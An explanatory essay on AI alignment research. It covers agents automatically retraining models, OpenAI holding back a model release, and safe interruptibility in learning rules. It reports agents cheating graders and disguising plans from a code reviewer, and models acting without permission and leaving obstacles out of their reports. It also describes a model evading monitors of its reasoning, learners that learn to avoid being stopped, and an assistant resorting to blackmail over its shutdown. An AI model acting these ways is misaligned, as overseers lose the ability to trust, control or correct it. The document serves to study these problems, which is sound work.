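### Ten failures, ten partial repairs

Several recent results are positive. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, used an agent to retrain models automatically, which reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's rules).

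The most extensive test is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and following instructions hidden in data. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a retraining method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, received a score and tried again.

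The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases and is now honest in 90%, the method has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, and that mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

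The agents found a method that worked for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers let agents practise on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a company that fixes a problem by training on the test that revealed it may not fix it more broadly.

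The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the humans submitted any. The humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full alignment training, reached 72%.

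For that experiment, Chen and colleagues had the agent work on all ten failures together, because correcting one can worsen another. They cite research in which training a model to be more consistent strengthened bad tendencies it already had. They also rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. A model that had only learned to spot tests would also score better, and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 found that recognising a test can be part of why a model behaves well.

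Reading the code also played a part, though people did little of it. One Claude model read the code of every proposed method before it ran, and another check compared the code with the agent's written description. A later search of the transcripts found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The results that Chen and colleagues reported included none of the cheating methods. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

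The study chose failures that existing benchmarks already measure, so it provides little evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research instead involves fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A company could then wrongly believe it had corrected a model. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their corrections persist after extensive training on other tasks. This may be the most important gap, since companies usually go on training their models.

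### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, as OpenAI had wanted. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

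*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The two changes could be related, because a model that has learned to push past obstacles might treat the lack of permission as another obstacle. That is a guess, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. It didn't have a ready explanation, even though it could see every weight and had all of its own training code.

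The decision is evidence that a company can stop a bad alteration if it tests the altered model before release and is willing to give up the launch. OpenAI didn't need to understand the regression to do this.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at about the level of the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a problem similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

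Both models were also easier to jailbreak in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Its stricter limits on cybersecurity help left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Either change would make it harder to tell whether the next correction has worked.

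OpenAI also changed its models' environment. Bloomberg reports that it cut off their internet access before it resumed training its most capable systems, and Infobae describes Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them. Both measures are more like the position limit that Knight lacked than a repair, since neither requires anyone to know which weights are responsible for a model's behavior.

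### Learners that adapt to being corrected

A system that learns as it works can also learn from being stopped. A delivery robot, for example, might earn 10 points by crossing a courtyard or 6 by taking a corridor. Children play in the courtyard, so half the time the robot enters it, a caretaker presses a button that makes it turn back, and it earns nothing. The designers want the robot to obey the button but not to learn anything from it, such as to cross when the caretaker is at lunch.

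Whether it does depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Two common rules both keep a table like those of the kettle sellers' programs. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, Q-learning updates the entry like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the step, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. The other rule, Sarsa, differs only in that term:

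Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next, including one that the button forced on it.

With γ set to 1 for simplicity, going on from the courtyard is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values entering the courtyard at 10 and continues to prefer it to the corridor. Sarsa averages what actually happens, 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it values entering the courtyard at 5 and learns to take the corridor. Its code doesn't mention the caretaker, but it has learned to treat her as a hazard in the environment.

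Researchers call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't change the behaviour it would eventually settle on as best without them. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa doesn't, but it gains the property if the designer changes its update rule to use the next action the learner would have chosen without interruption, instead of the one it actually took.

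For this to work, the robot has to try every action often enough to learn its value. If the caretaker pressed the button every time, the robot would never learn that crossing earns 10. The interruption also has to count as a change of action. If the caretaker instead picks the robot up and carries it back, the robot records that it chose to go on and earned nothing. Going on then earns only 5 on average, and even Q-learning will avoid the courtyard.

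Safe interruptibility also lowers the robot's score. While the interruptions continue, the Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 points a trip and the Sarsa robot earns 6. A self-optimising system that chose its own learning rule by score would therefore switch to Sarsa. The change would look like an improvement and would alter only a single term in one line of code.

With several learners, protecting each one separately isn't enough. Suppose a second robot follows the first across the courtyard and gets stuck whenever the first turns back. Nobody has overridden the second robot's action, so its learning rule has nothing to correct for, and it learns to stay away from the first. One proposed remedy is to tell every learner whenever somebody interrupts any of them, so that they can all leave that experience out. Designers then need to know which learners affect each other, and hidden interactions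 make that hard.

These results concern what a learner picks up from being interrupted. An agent built on a language model can work out from what it reads that somebody might stop it, even if nobody ever has. The e-mail assistant in Anthropic's blackmail test learned of its planned shutdown from messages in its inbox, and changing the learning rule would not have kept it from understanding them.
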